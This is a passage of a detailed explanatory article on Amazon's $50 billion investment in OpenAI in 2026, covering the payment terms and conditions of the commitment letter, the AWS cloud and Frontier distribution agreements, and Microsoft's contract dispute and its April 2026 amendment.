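# Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI: the payments, the stake of about 5% and the cloud agreements

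## The two companies and the deal of February 2026

In February 2026 Amazon, the American retail and cloud computing company, agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, the developer of the chatbot ChatGPT. On the same day the two companies signed contracts under which OpenAI buys computing from Amazon and Amazon offers services built on OpenAI's models. Amazon had paid the full amount by 31 July 2026, according to *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, an article in the trade publication PYMNTS about Amazon's filing that day with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Press reports put Amazon's resulting stake at about 5%.

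### OpenAI and its need for money

OpenAI is based in San Francisco and began as a non-profit. In October 2025 regulators in California and Delaware let it adopt a new structure meant to help it raise capital and earn a profit, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI signs $38 billion deal to power AI tools* (2025). Amazon bought shares in the profit-making company, OpenAI Group PBC. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, controls that company. A public benefit corporation (PBC) can pay profits to shareholders, but its directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.

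At the end of March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, over 50 million subscribers and revenue of $2 billion a month. Its revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, but it lost $21 billion that year, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026).

Computing power explains most of this. OpenAI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, both to train each new model and to run its models for users, so its bills rise as its audience grows. The Associated Press reported that by November 2025 OpenAI had taken on more than $1 trillion of financial obligations for data centres and chips. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February 2026, and that the figure in its investor presentation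 had risen to $856 billion by July.

Analysts usually measure the shortfall as "cash burn", the cash a company spends minus the cash it takes in. When OpenAI announced its funding round in February, it had just added $111 billion to its forecast of future burn, almost exactly the $110 billion it was raising, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise lines up almost exactly* (2026). The July presentation cut projected burn to $278 billion. But OpenAI is now on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its operating loss in a single quarter was $13.5 billion, according to a Financial Times figure cited in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

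OpenAI is a private company and discloses little about its finances, so several of these numbers come from investor documents or unnamed insiders and may be inexact. Its spending is clearly large, though. At the 2026 rate, Amazon's $50 billion would last OpenAI about thirteen months.

### AWS and Amazon's reasons for investing

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's cloud computing business. It runs data centres and rents out the computers, storage and software in them, so customers can use as much computing as they need without building their own. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter, describes AWS as the largest cloud platform in the world. AWS also earns most of Amazon's profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion, about 23% of the company's total, and operating income of $17.8 billion, about 63% of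 the total.

A cloud company has commercial reasons to own part of an AI developer that an ordinary fund lacks, because the developer is also its customer. Few customers buy as much computing, and data centres on the scale Amazon planned need customers with long contracts. Amazon had planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, and GeekWire reported that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said those projections already included the OpenAI partnership.

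Amazon also wants buyers for Trainium, the AI chip it designs as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's. GeekWire counted OpenAI as the second major AI laboratory to commit to the chip, after Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. AWS customers were also asking for OpenAI's models. In the companies' joint announcement, Jassy spoke of "lots of developers and companies eager to run services" that use those models on AWS.

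Another reason to invest is the hope that the shares will rise, as Amazon had seen happen with Anthropic. It put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), and on 31 March 2026 it valued its Anthropic holdings on its books at about $74 billion, according to the filing quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026). A gain like that makes a second investment easier to defend, though most of the gain was still unrealized.

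OpenAI can spend Amazon's investment on Amazon's own services. Such "circular" deals were already worrying some investors in November 2025. That month, the Associated Press reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had dismissed the doubters' "breathless concern" and called the spending a bet on continued revenue growth.

Amazon and OpenAI signed a non-disclosure agreement in May 2023, four months before Amazon first invested in Anthropic. OpenAI's terms with Microsoft, its long-standing backer, probably kept Amazon from investing in OpenAI sooner, according to GeekWire. Microsoft had the right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI could not develop products jointly with anyone else. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and relaxed the restriction on joint products. OpenAI and Amazon announced a $38 billion cloud contract the following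 week. By mid-December, they were discussing a $10 billion investment by Amazon. *Experts say Amazon is playing the long game* (Roytburg, 2025) covers that proposal. Ten weeks later, the companies agreed on $50 billion.

### The funding round

A private company usually raises money by selling new shares to investors in a funding round. For example, investors might agree that a bakery chain with 800,000 shares is worth $8 million, or $10 a share, before the round. This is its pre-money valuation. If a new investor then pays $2 million for 200,000 new shares, the chain has a million shares and an extra $2 million in cash. Its post-money valuation is therefore $10 million, and the new investor owns 20% of it. (Dividing the $2 million by the pre-money valuation would wrongly give 25%.) If the investor pays half now and half next year, it owns 100,000 of 900,000 shares, or about 11%, until the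 second payment.

Investors in such rounds generally receive preferred stock, while founders and employees hold common stock. Preferred stock typically gives its holders the right to be repaid first if someone buys the company or it closes down, and the right to convert their shares into common stock. Suppose the bakery does badly and a buyer pays only $4 million for it. The newcomer can take its $2 million back first, which is more than the $800,000 it would get from a fifth of the price. If the buyer pays $30 million, the newcomer does better to convert and take a fifth, which is $6 million.

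Amazon bought Series C preferred stock, which turns into common stock when OpenAI goes public. Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the published text of one of the agreements, also refers to a conversion price that adjusts in holders' favour if OpenAI later issues shares on terms that dilute them. Amazon did not file the certificate that sets out the full rights of the class, so the bakery's repayment terms are only a guide to what is normal.

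OpenAI announced the funding round on 27 February 2026. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) gave the total as $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. More investors, including Microsoft, joined over the next month, and individuals put in over $3 billion through their banks. When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI announced $122 billion of committed capital and a post-money valuation of $852 billion.

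The $852 billion valuation was the $730 billion valuation before the round plus the full $122 billion, so it included money OpenAI did not yet have. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) noted at the time that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a milestone. The usual headline that OpenAI had "raised $122 billion" therefore overstated the cash in hand by at least $35 billion. Amazon's whole commitment was about 41% of the round, and its unconditional $15 billion was about 12%.

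In November, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) described new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, nearly one and a half times the earlier $852 billion. OpenAI had lowered its target from at least $1.4 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). As of December 2026, OpenAI had not held an initial public offering (IPO), the usual way for a company to go public.

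### What the companies signed

"The Amazon deal" refers to several contracts between different legal entities. Amazon disclosed four of them on 27 February in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the form US companies use to announce major events to shareholders.

- Under the share purchase agreement, an Amazon subsidiary called Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings LLC was to buy 21,812,252 Series C shares for $15 billion on 31 March 2026.
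- Under the equity commitment letter agreement, or commitment letter, the same subsidiary promised to buy another 50,895,254 shares for $35 billion at a later date, with Amazon.com, Inc. as guarantor.
- Under the AWS services contract, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to the $38 billion of cloud services it had already agreed to buy.
- Under the joint collaboration agreement, between Amazon Web Services, Inc. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC, services that use OpenAI models become available to Amazon and on AWS.

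Both share purchases work out at about $687.69 a share. The contracts also depend on one another. If the joint collaboration agreement had ended early, any commitment to pay the rest of the $35 billion would have ended too.

Amazon published only one of the four, the commitment letter, and blacked out several of its most important definitions. Outsiders therefore know the terms of the share purchases in some detail, including that the second is $552.02 short of $35 billion. For the cloud agreements, they rely largely on what the companies chose to announce. The announced terms included a service for running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps), which AWS and OpenAI would build together, and a right for AWS to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies managing teams of such agents.

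### From the first contract to the last payment

Nine months separate the first AWS contract from the filing that reported the final payment.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2025 | OpenAI and Amazon announce a $38 billion contract for AWS computing | Associated Press |
| 17 December 2025 | Fortune covers a possible $10 billion Amazon investment in OpenAI | Roytburg |
| 27 February 2026 | The companies announce the four agreements, and OpenAI announces a $110 billion round | Amazon; OpenAI |
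| 31 March 2026 | OpenAI closes the round at $122 billion; Amazon's $15 billion share purchase falls due | OpenAI; Amazon |
| 30 April 2026 | Amazon's quarterly report shows $15.0 billion invested in the first quarter and a commitment to buy $35.0 billion more | Calcbench |
| April to June 2026 | Amazon pays $13.7 billion of the $35 billion | PYMNTS |
| July 2026 | Amazon pays the remaining $21.3 billion | PYMNTS |
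| 31 July 2026 | Amazon discloses that it has completed the investment | PYMNTS |

Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the $35 billion, or 39%, before the end of June, and had paid the rest by the time the news broke. The most common mistake about this sequence is to say that Amazon paid the $35 billion on 1 August, which is the date of the news coverage. Amazon filed on a Friday, and the story spread over the weekend. Drecksler (2026), in *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment*, published that Sunday, reports those two payments correctly but says the first $15 billion went in "at signing". The companies signed on 27 February, and Amazon's purchase was not due until 31 March.

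## When Amazon had to pay the $35 billion

Under the commitment letter, Amazon could buy the second block of OpenAI shares whenever it liked, but had to buy it only if OpenAI met the milestones or gave notice that it was going public (Exhibit 10.1 to Amazon's *Form 8-K*, 2026).

### Three routes to payment

Under the first route, Amazon could decide "in its sole discretion" to buy all or part of the remaining shares at any time before OpenAI went public, as often as it wished. It only had to send written notice, which could be an email, and the purchase closed on the sixth business day afterwards. OpenAI could not refuse if Amazon had kept its own promises. It could delay the closing by up to 20 more business days for reasonable regulatory reasons, but not after it had agreed to sell itself or had told Amazon of a coming listing.

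OpenAI could also force payment by meeting the milestones, which the letter calls a "mandatory funding event". It then had two business days to send Amazon a notice, and Amazon had to buy every remaining share five business days after receiving it. A late notice gave Amazon more time to pay but did not cancel the obligation. Amazon redacted the end of this clause, which may contain an exception to the obligation.

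The remaining route was a public listing in the United States, through an IPO or a direct listing, in which existing shares start trading without the company selling new ones. To list, a company files a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), often confidentially at first. OpenAI had to notify Amazon after its confidential filing and at least six weeks before it expected to list. Amazon then had to buy all the remaining shares four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI published its S-1, whichever came later.

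In the body of the 8-K, Amazon summarised this as a duty to buy when OpenAI completes a listing, but under the letter's timetable the payment would normally have been due earlier. For example, if OpenAI had expected to list on 15 June 2027, notified Amazon on 4 May and published its S-1 on 17 May, Amazon's payment would have been due on 1 June, two weeks before trading began. If OpenAI had then called off the listing at the last moment, Amazon would apparently still have had to pay, because nothing in the legible text cancels the purchase. If OpenAI had abandoned the listing before publishing the S-1, the payment would probably never have come due.

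Amazon could pay the $35 billion before any of these events happened, and the most common mistake in reports of the deal is to think it could not. The mistake comes from the press release, in which Amazon and OpenAI announced that the money would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". Andy Jassy gave the same impression that morning, when he told CNBC (2026) that the second instalment would come "when certain milestones are met". James drew the natural conclusion in *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI*: "Until one of those conditions is met, the investment stands at $15 billion."

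But the milestones and the listing limited only OpenAI's power to demand the money. After its first purchase, Amazon could pay the rest whenever it chose. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* explained this at the time, and Amazon repeated it a few weeks later in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for January to March. The words "in the coming months" were also misleading, because the letter set no such schedule and the commitment could have run for almost three years.

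### What had to be true on the day

The letter also contained closing conditions, which had to be met on the day the money and shares changed hands. Most of them protected Amazon, and Amazon could waive them.

- OpenAI's statements about itself in the share purchase agreement had to remain true, and its chief executive or chief financial officer had to certify this. For the less fundamental statements, an error excused Amazon only if it pointed to a "material adverse effect", meaning serious harm to the company.
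- OpenAI had to have kept its promises to Amazon under the agreements connected with the investment.
- Regulators had to have given certain approvals, and no law or court order could forbid the purchase.
- OpenAI could not have signed an agreement to sell itself.
- OpenAI and its group could not be in bankruptcy or similar proceedings.
- No "specified event" could be unresolved, as far as the surrounding clauses show. Amazon blacked out both the condition and the definition.
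- Two conditions concerned the commercial agreements between the companies. Amazon blacked out both.

Two more conditions refer to clauses of the unpublished share purchase agreement.

Since Amazon could waive these conditions, they limited what OpenAI could demand much more than what Amazon could do. For example, if a buyer had agreed to pay $900 a share for OpenAI, OpenAI could no longer have made Amazon buy. Amazon could still have chosen to buy at about $687.69 and sell to the bidder, for a profit of roughly $212 a share. If the bid had been $500, Amazon could have kept its money by doing nothing. OpenAI had to give Amazon at least seven business days' warning before such a sale closed, and Amazon had to complete any purchase at least two business days before the closing.

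If regulatory approval was missing or a specified event was unresolved, a compulsory payment was postponed until five business days after the problem was resolved. If Amazon could legally buy only some of the shares, it had to buy those and leave the rest for later.

The conditions were also looser if the purchase happened after OpenAI went public. Amazon would then have received common stock, and the material adverse effect test would no longer have applied, so a bad year at OpenAI would probably not have excused Amazon from buying.

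### The guarantee and the remedies

Amazon was to buy the shares through a subsidiary. A company set up to hold shares may have little money of its own, so the parent, Amazon.com, Inc., guaranteed the whole $35 billion obligation "irrevocably and unconditionally". OpenAI could claim the money from the parent without suing the subsidiary first, and the parent would have had to pay even if the subsidiary was bankrupt. The parent also confirmed that it had enough assets to cover the payment. The guarantee expired with the commitment but still covered debts that had already arisen.

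If either company had broken the agreement, the other could have asked a Delaware court for specific performance, an order to carry out the contract. Both agreed not to argue that such an order would be inappropriate. They also limited damages to the part of the $35 billion that Amazon had not yet paid. If Amazon had bought $10 billion of the shares and then refused to continue, the limit would have been $25 billion. The limit did not apply to intentional fraud or wilful misconduct, and claims under the cloud and collaboration contracts did not count towards it.

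OpenAI would probably have preferred an order forcing Amazon to buy the shares to a claim for damages. If Amazon had refused to buy, OpenAI would still have owned the shares and could have offered them to someone else. If other investors had paid $30 billion for them, OpenAI's direct loss would have been about $5 billion. The letter also protected Amazon, but not OpenAI, from claims for lost profits and other indirect losses. OpenAI therefore could not have sought compensation for, say, a data centre it had to cancel because the money was late.

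Amazon could also have asked the court to make OpenAI issue the shares at the agreed price if their value had risen well above $687.69 and OpenAI had refused to sell.

### How the commitment could end

The commitment ended as soon as any one of four things happened:

- Amazon paid the full amount and received the shares.
- One of the companies validly ended the joint collaboration agreement.
- Twelve months passed after a listing, if a specified event had occurred before the listing and was still unresolved.
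- The date reached 31 December 2028.

In each case, Amazon's right to buy ended when its duty to buy did. If a company had wilfully and materially broken the agreement before then, it remained liable for the breach.

The link to the joint collaboration agreement may have been the most important of these terms, because it tied a promise to invest to a separate commercial contract. As GeekWire pointed out, nobody outside the companies knows how that unpublished contract could end. If OpenAI could end it early, OpenAI could also have cancelled Amazon's right to buy at the old price. If Amazon could end it early, Amazon could have avoided paying. The legible text contains no similar term ending the commitment if the cloud services contract ends, though the blacked-out commercial conditions may have referred to that contract.

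The two companies could also change or waive any term by written agreement, so what Amazon owed later in the year may differ from the terms in the letter published in February.

### What Amazon blacked out

SEC rules let a company leave some details out of a contract it publishes. Amazon stated at the top of the letter that the omitted information "is not material" and is of a kind it treats as private or confidential. Yet the omissions include the definition of the event that could have made it pay $35 billion within about a week.

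The legible clauses give some idea of what the missing definitions cover. OpenAI had to report a specified event within two business days of its senior management learning of it, and the letter provides for such an event to end. The event therefore looks like a problem that might be cleared up, such as a lawsuit or a regulator's order, rather than a technical achievement. "Material breach" is also defined, but none of the legible clauses use the term, so it must appear in a blacked-out one, most likely in the two commercial conditions. If so, a serious breach of one of the commercial contracts could have freed Amazon from having to buy, even if nobody had ended the contract. Amazon also blacked out the list of regulatory approvals it needed.

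Most press attention went to the milestones, particularly whether they included artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches human abilities across a wide range of tasks. The idea came from The Information's *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, published before the companies signed. Three people involved, who had communicated with OpenAI executives, told the publication that the $35 billion "could hinge" on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public, and that the companies were still negotiating the terms. Reuters could not immediately verify the account, according to The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*.

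Those sources were right about everything that outsiders could later check. Amazon invested $15 billion first and promised $35 billion more, and a public listing was one of the events that could oblige it to pay. Their account of AGI is therefore worth taking seriously. But they were describing a draft, and the companies could have replaced or redefined that milestone before signing. In its 8-K, Amazon also referred to "specified milestones" in the plural, so AGI was probably not the only one, if it was one at all.

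OpenAI had to send its notice within two business days of the milestones being met, so the companies had to be able to agree on the date. People disagree about what AGI means, so a contract that used the term would have needed a much more exact test, such as a score, a level of revenue or a panel's decision.

GeekWire treated the AGI theory as speculation and thought Sam Altman had signalled that it was wrong. Its evidence was a remark Altman made on CNBC: "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." The transcript shows that this is weak evidence. The interviewer had brought up OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, some of whose terms depended on AGI, and asked whether the new deals had similar "AGI term limits". Altman was denying that AGI would end the new agreements, not that it could oblige Amazon to pay. Earlier in the interview, when asked whether other investors had the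 same conditions as Amazon, he talked about a possible IPO and did not describe the milestones.

The Financial Times later gave an account close to The Information's. According to Zhang Yaqi (2026), who summarised it in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn, the triggers were a listing or a major technical breakthrough in AI, and OpenAI had reached neither when Amazon finished paying. This account may be independent confirmation or a looser restatement of the February report. The listing trigger is certain because it is in the published letter. Some kind of AGI milestone is plausible but unconfirmed, and James was wrong to present it as an established term of the deal.

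### The price, and four cases

Amazon would have paid about $687.69 a share by every route, the same price as in its first purchase. Only a change in the share structure could have altered that price. For example, if OpenAI had split each share in two, Amazon would have bought twice as many shares at half the price.

The protection against dilution also covered shares that Amazon had not yet bought. As a simple example, suppose a preferred share costs $100 and converts into one common share. The company later sells new shares cheaply, and its rules respond by lowering the conversion price to $80. Each $100 preferred share now converts into 1.25 common shares. Normally only investors who already held the stock would benefit. Under the letter, a share that Amazon bought after the cheap sale would also have converted into 1.25. Amazon could therefore wait without losing this protection. (The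 numbers are invented.)

The table covers four cases, assuming that Amazon had not voluntarily bought any of the $35 billion of shares and that the closing conditions were met. If Amazon had already bought some, each case would have applied only to the rest.

| Case | Who could compel whom | Amount | Price per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI meets the milestones in 2026 | OpenAI could compel Amazon to buy, five business days after notice | $35 billion | $687.69 |
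| OpenAI lists in 2027 | OpenAI could compel Amazon to buy, normally before trading began | $35 billion | $687.69, or the equivalent in common stock if the purchase came after the listing |
| The joint collaboration agreement ends first | Neither could compel the other | Nothing | None, as Amazon's right to buy at $687.69 has ended |
| No milestones and no listing by the end of 2028 | Amazon could compel OpenAI to sell until the deadline; OpenAI could not compel Amazon to buy | Any amount up to $35 billion, then nothing | $687.69 until the deadline |

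In the first two cases, Amazon could also have sent its own notice before OpenAI acted. The milestones and the listing gave OpenAI certainty that the money would come even if Amazon no longer wanted to invest.

That certainty could have cost Amazon money if a regulatory delay had pushed the purchase past the listing. Suppose each preferred share converted into one common share. If the common stock was trading at $500, Amazon would have had to pay $35 billion for shares worth about $25.4 billion. At $1,000, the same shares would have been worth about $50.9 billion.

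If the joint collaboration agreement had ended, Amazon would have kept the shares it had already bought, including those bought with the first $15 billion. OpenAI would have had to raise the rest of the investment elsewhere, at whatever price investors were then willing to pay.

In the last case, Amazon would have had the whole period to watch OpenAI's progress and decide. Because the deadline falls on a Sunday and Christmas Day is not a business day, Amazon would have needed to give notice by Wednesday 20 December 2028 to complete a purchase on the last business day of the year. Giving notice in November would have been safer, since OpenAI could have used its 20-day regulatory delay to push the closing past the deadline.

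## What AWS may sell, and what Microsoft's contract allowed

The joint collaboration agreement, whose early end would have cancelled the $35 billion commitment, also covers what AWS may sell. The agreement is unpublished, so the best public evidence of AWS's rights is Amazon and OpenAI's press release of 27 February 2026, in which they announced that AWS would be "the exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider for OpenAI Frontier".

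### One exclusive right

That right covers only Frontier, not OpenAI's models in general, ChatGPT or the computing that OpenAI buys. "Third-party" means a company other than OpenAI, so OpenAI can still sell Frontier itself. "Cloud" suggests that the right bars AWS's direct rivals, such as Google Cloud, from selling Frontier, but probably doesn't stop a consulting firm from setting it up for a client, though only the unpublished contract could settle that.

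Customers can buy Frontier directly from OpenAI or through AWS, but not from Google Cloud. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* described a plan in which AWS would run Frontier for customers who bought it from Amazon, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would run it for customers who bought it from OpenAI.

OpenAI can also sell services that compete with AWS's. In September 2026 it launched one that runs customers' agents for them, according to its *Introducing the Agents API* (2026).

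OpenAI buys computing from several companies and sells its models through more than one cloud. In October 2025 it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to Microsoft (2025), which is more than the $138 billion it had promised AWS by the end of February 2026. The most common error in reports of the deal is to say that "AWS is now OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider". The error probably comes from shortening the phrase in the press release, which is wrong without the words "third-party" and "Frontier".

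The companies announced the right on 27 February, a month before Amazon's first payment fell due, and neither the press release nor the 8-K makes it depend on the $35 billion. Some accounts nonetheless describe it as something Amazon received for completing its investment.

Amazon and OpenAI also agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's consumer products. Amazon's developers can use these alongside Nova, the company's own family of models. The press release does not describe this part of the deal as exclusive.

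### How Frontier works

OpenAI (2026) introduced Frontier on 5 February, three weeks before the Amazon deal. It is meant for large companies that have or expect to have many AI agents. Such a company may build some agents itself, buy some from OpenAI and get others with its business software. Each agent has its own logins and sees only part of the company's data, so adding more agents can create as much confusion as help.

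A company first connects Frontier to its data warehouses, customer records, ticketing systems and internal applications, so that all its agents use the same information. Administrators then build new agents or import existing ones, decide what each may see and do, and manage the bills, according to *Management for Agents*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter. Each agent has its own identity, similar to an employee's staff account.

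The agents can then read files, run code and use other software. They keep memories of earlier tasks to use in later ones. They can run on the company's own machines, in its cloud account or on servers that OpenAI manages. Employees can reach them through ChatGPT, OpenAI's Atlas browser or the software they already use. Frontier also includes tools for evaluating the agents' work, so managers can see which agents do well and correct the others.

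OpenAI gave the example of a manufacturer whose engineers spent nearly half their time finding out why hardware tests had failed. Agents now gather the simulation logs, internal documents and code for each failure and look for the most likely cause. OpenAI said this cut the work from about four hours per failure to a few minutes. It did not name the company or describe how it measured the reduction.

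In February OpenAI offered Frontier only to a limited set of customers. It named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first, and sent its own engineers to work with customers' teams. It promised wider availability "over the next few months".

### Stateless calls and the Stateful Runtime Environment

The other main product in the press release was the Stateful Runtime Environment. AWS and OpenAI would build it together and offer it on Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to AI models from several developers. The distinction between "stateful" and "stateless" also mattered to Microsoft's lawyers.

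Programs usually reach an AI model through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to send requests to another. In a stateless API, the service keeps nothing between requests, so the developer has to resend the whole history each time, as VentureBeat explained. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and then asks how many people live there, the second request must include the first question and answer, because nothing else in it identifies "there" as Lima.

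This is easy enough for a short conversation, but an agent also has to keep track of which tools it has used, what it is waiting for and what it may do. With a stateless API, developers must write the software to track all this themselves, including the parts that handle errors and restart interrupted tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Stateful Runtime Environment for Agents in Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The new runtime would do it for them by carrying forward a "working context", which consists of the agent's memory and history, the state of its tools and the task, its use of the computing environment, and the limits on its identity and permissions.

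For example, a manufacturer might use an agent to check invoices. (The case is invented.)

- **Monday:** A supplier sends an invoice for $100,000 for 500 pumps. The agent looks up the order and finds that the warehouse recorded only 450. It emails the warehouse and stops.
- **Tuesday:** The warehouse does not reply. The agent does nothing, but the runtime keeps a record of the invoice, the discrepancy and the question.
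- **Wednesday:** The warehouse confirms that 450 pumps arrived. The agent picks up the task and works out that the company owes $90,000. It may not approve payments above $50,000, so it asks a finance manager.
- **Friday:** The manager approves. The agent sends the payment, but the bank's system fails to respond. The runtime has a record of the attempt, so the agent checks whether the money went out before it tries again.

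With a stateless API, the manufacturer's own program would have had to save Monday's findings, match Wednesday's email to the right invoice, send all of this to the model again and enforce the $50,000 limit. If the programmers had forgotten to record Friday's failed attempt, the company might have paid the supplier twice.

In both cases, the model generally starts afresh at each step, and the software around it supplies the context. The runtime changes who writes and operates that software.

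*OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* warned that the runtime could make switching clouds more expensive, depending on what it stores and how easily customers can move that data. If the manufacturer had thousands of half-finished invoices in the runtime, it would need to move their records as well as its code.

### What Microsoft could veto before April 2026

Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and Azure was the exclusive home of OpenAI's API. Both rights would last until OpenAI achieved AGI, which an independent panel of experts would have to verify. OpenAI could develop some products with other companies, but the type of product determined where they could run it:

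- API products developed with another company had to run on Azure.
- Products that were not APIs could run on any cloud.
- OpenAI could give US national security customers access to its API on any cloud.

Amazon therefore could not add OpenAI's latest models to Bedrock beside Anthropic's, because developers would have called them through an API, and Microsoft's contract required OpenAI's API products to run on Azure. But AWS could host the Stateful Runtime Environment if it counted as a finished service for running agents rather than an API product.

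On the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on how the two contracts fitted together. Azure remained the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs, including those that developers bought directly from OpenAI. Azure would also host any stateless calls to OpenAI's models that resulted from the work with Amazon. OpenAI's own products, "including Frontier", would stay on Azure, and Microsoft would continue to receive a share of the revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers.

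The October announcement refers to API products without using the word "stateless". Microsoft and OpenAI said in February that none of the terms had changed, so the unpublished contract may have contained the narrower definition all along. Alternatively, the two companies may have chosen the word because it left room for Amazon. In either case, *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* was right that the distinction had a legal purpose as well as a technical meaning.

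The joint statement left a difficulty with Frontier, which AWS was to distribute and Azure was to host. These promises were compatible if AWS only sold Frontier and Azure ran it for everyone, but much harder to reconcile if AWS would run the copies it sold.

### The threat of a lawsuit

On 18 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon. Tanna (2026) writes in *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* that the dispute was over whether OpenAI could offer Frontier through AWS without breaking its promise to Microsoft. Microsoft executives thought the plan was unworkable and would violate the spirit of the contract, if not its letter. "We will sue them if they breach it," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper.

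In a milder official comment, Microsoft said it was confident that OpenAI understood the importance of meeting its legal obligations, according to Business Today's *Microsoft weighs legal action over OpenAI-AWS deal* (2026). The three companies were trying to settle the matter before Frontier's launch on AWS.

The report is good evidence that Microsoft objected, but weaker evidence that it would have sued, because the threat came from an unnamed person on one side of a negotiation in which a threat was useful. Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and BTW Media later found no public record of a lawsuit.

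The press accounts do not explain why Microsoft's executives thought the plan unworkable, but the invoice example suggests a possible reason. On Wednesday, the runtime has the record of Monday's work, but it still has to send that record to an OpenAI model to decide what to do next. Microsoft could have argued that this request was a stateless call like any other and had to go to Azure. Amazon and OpenAI could have replied that the customer never makes such a call and is buying a complete service.

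If Microsoft had won that argument, AWS could have stored the agents' memories while Azure ran the models. The service would have been more awkward to build, and Amazon would have lost much of the computing business it hoped to gain. Outsiders cannot say which side had the better case without seeing the contract's definitions.

Headlines about a "$50 billion cloud deal" confused the dispute further by treating Amazon's share purchase and the sale of Frontier through AWS as one transaction. A ruling in Microsoft's favour would not by itself have cancelled the share purchase.

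### The amendment of 27 April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI settled the question by changing their contract. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same list of new terms on 27 April, less than six weeks after the Financial Times report.

| Subject | Terms announced in October 2025 | Terms announced on 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI may sell | API products on Azure only, with an exception for national security customers; non-API products on any cloud | All products on any cloud |
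| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Runs through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Runs through 2032; not exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel verifies AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |
| Order of release | No general rule announced | Azure first, with an exception |

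OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," which means the old AGI clause is gone, as Directions on Microsoft (2026) pointed out. OpenAI can no longer end the payments early by reaching AGI, but the total is now capped at an amount the companies did not disclose.

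Microsoft may therefore profit when AWS sells OpenAI's models. If OpenAI receives $1 billion from sales through AWS, Microsoft's 20% share is $200 million, provided the payments have not reached the cap. This assumes that revenue from other clouds still counts toward Microsoft's share, as Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed in February. The April announcement mentions no change to that rule.

OpenAI's products must "ship first on Azure" unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, the exception lets OpenAI launch a product elsewhere first only if both conditions are met. The companies did not say how long Azure's lead must be, so a single day might be enough.

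The release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model at the time, shows how small the practical effect can be. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, according to *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (Deutscher, 2026). AWS customers had it five days later. *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026), a post dated 22 September, covers the GPT-6 models on Azure, but its date does not establish when Astra first arrived there, so it is unclear whether Azure had the model before AWS, or by how long.

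The amendment removed a restriction in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but it could not cancel what OpenAI had promised Amazon, so "any cloud" overstates where OpenAI can offer Frontier. If the February terms still apply, Google Cloud cannot sell Frontier unless Amazon agrees. Azure can still host it for OpenAI's direct customers, so OpenAI could release Frontier on Azure first without breaking its promise to AWS.

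For Amazon, the amendment removed the main legal threat to its plans while most or all of the $35 billion was still unpaid.

### What AWS has put on sale

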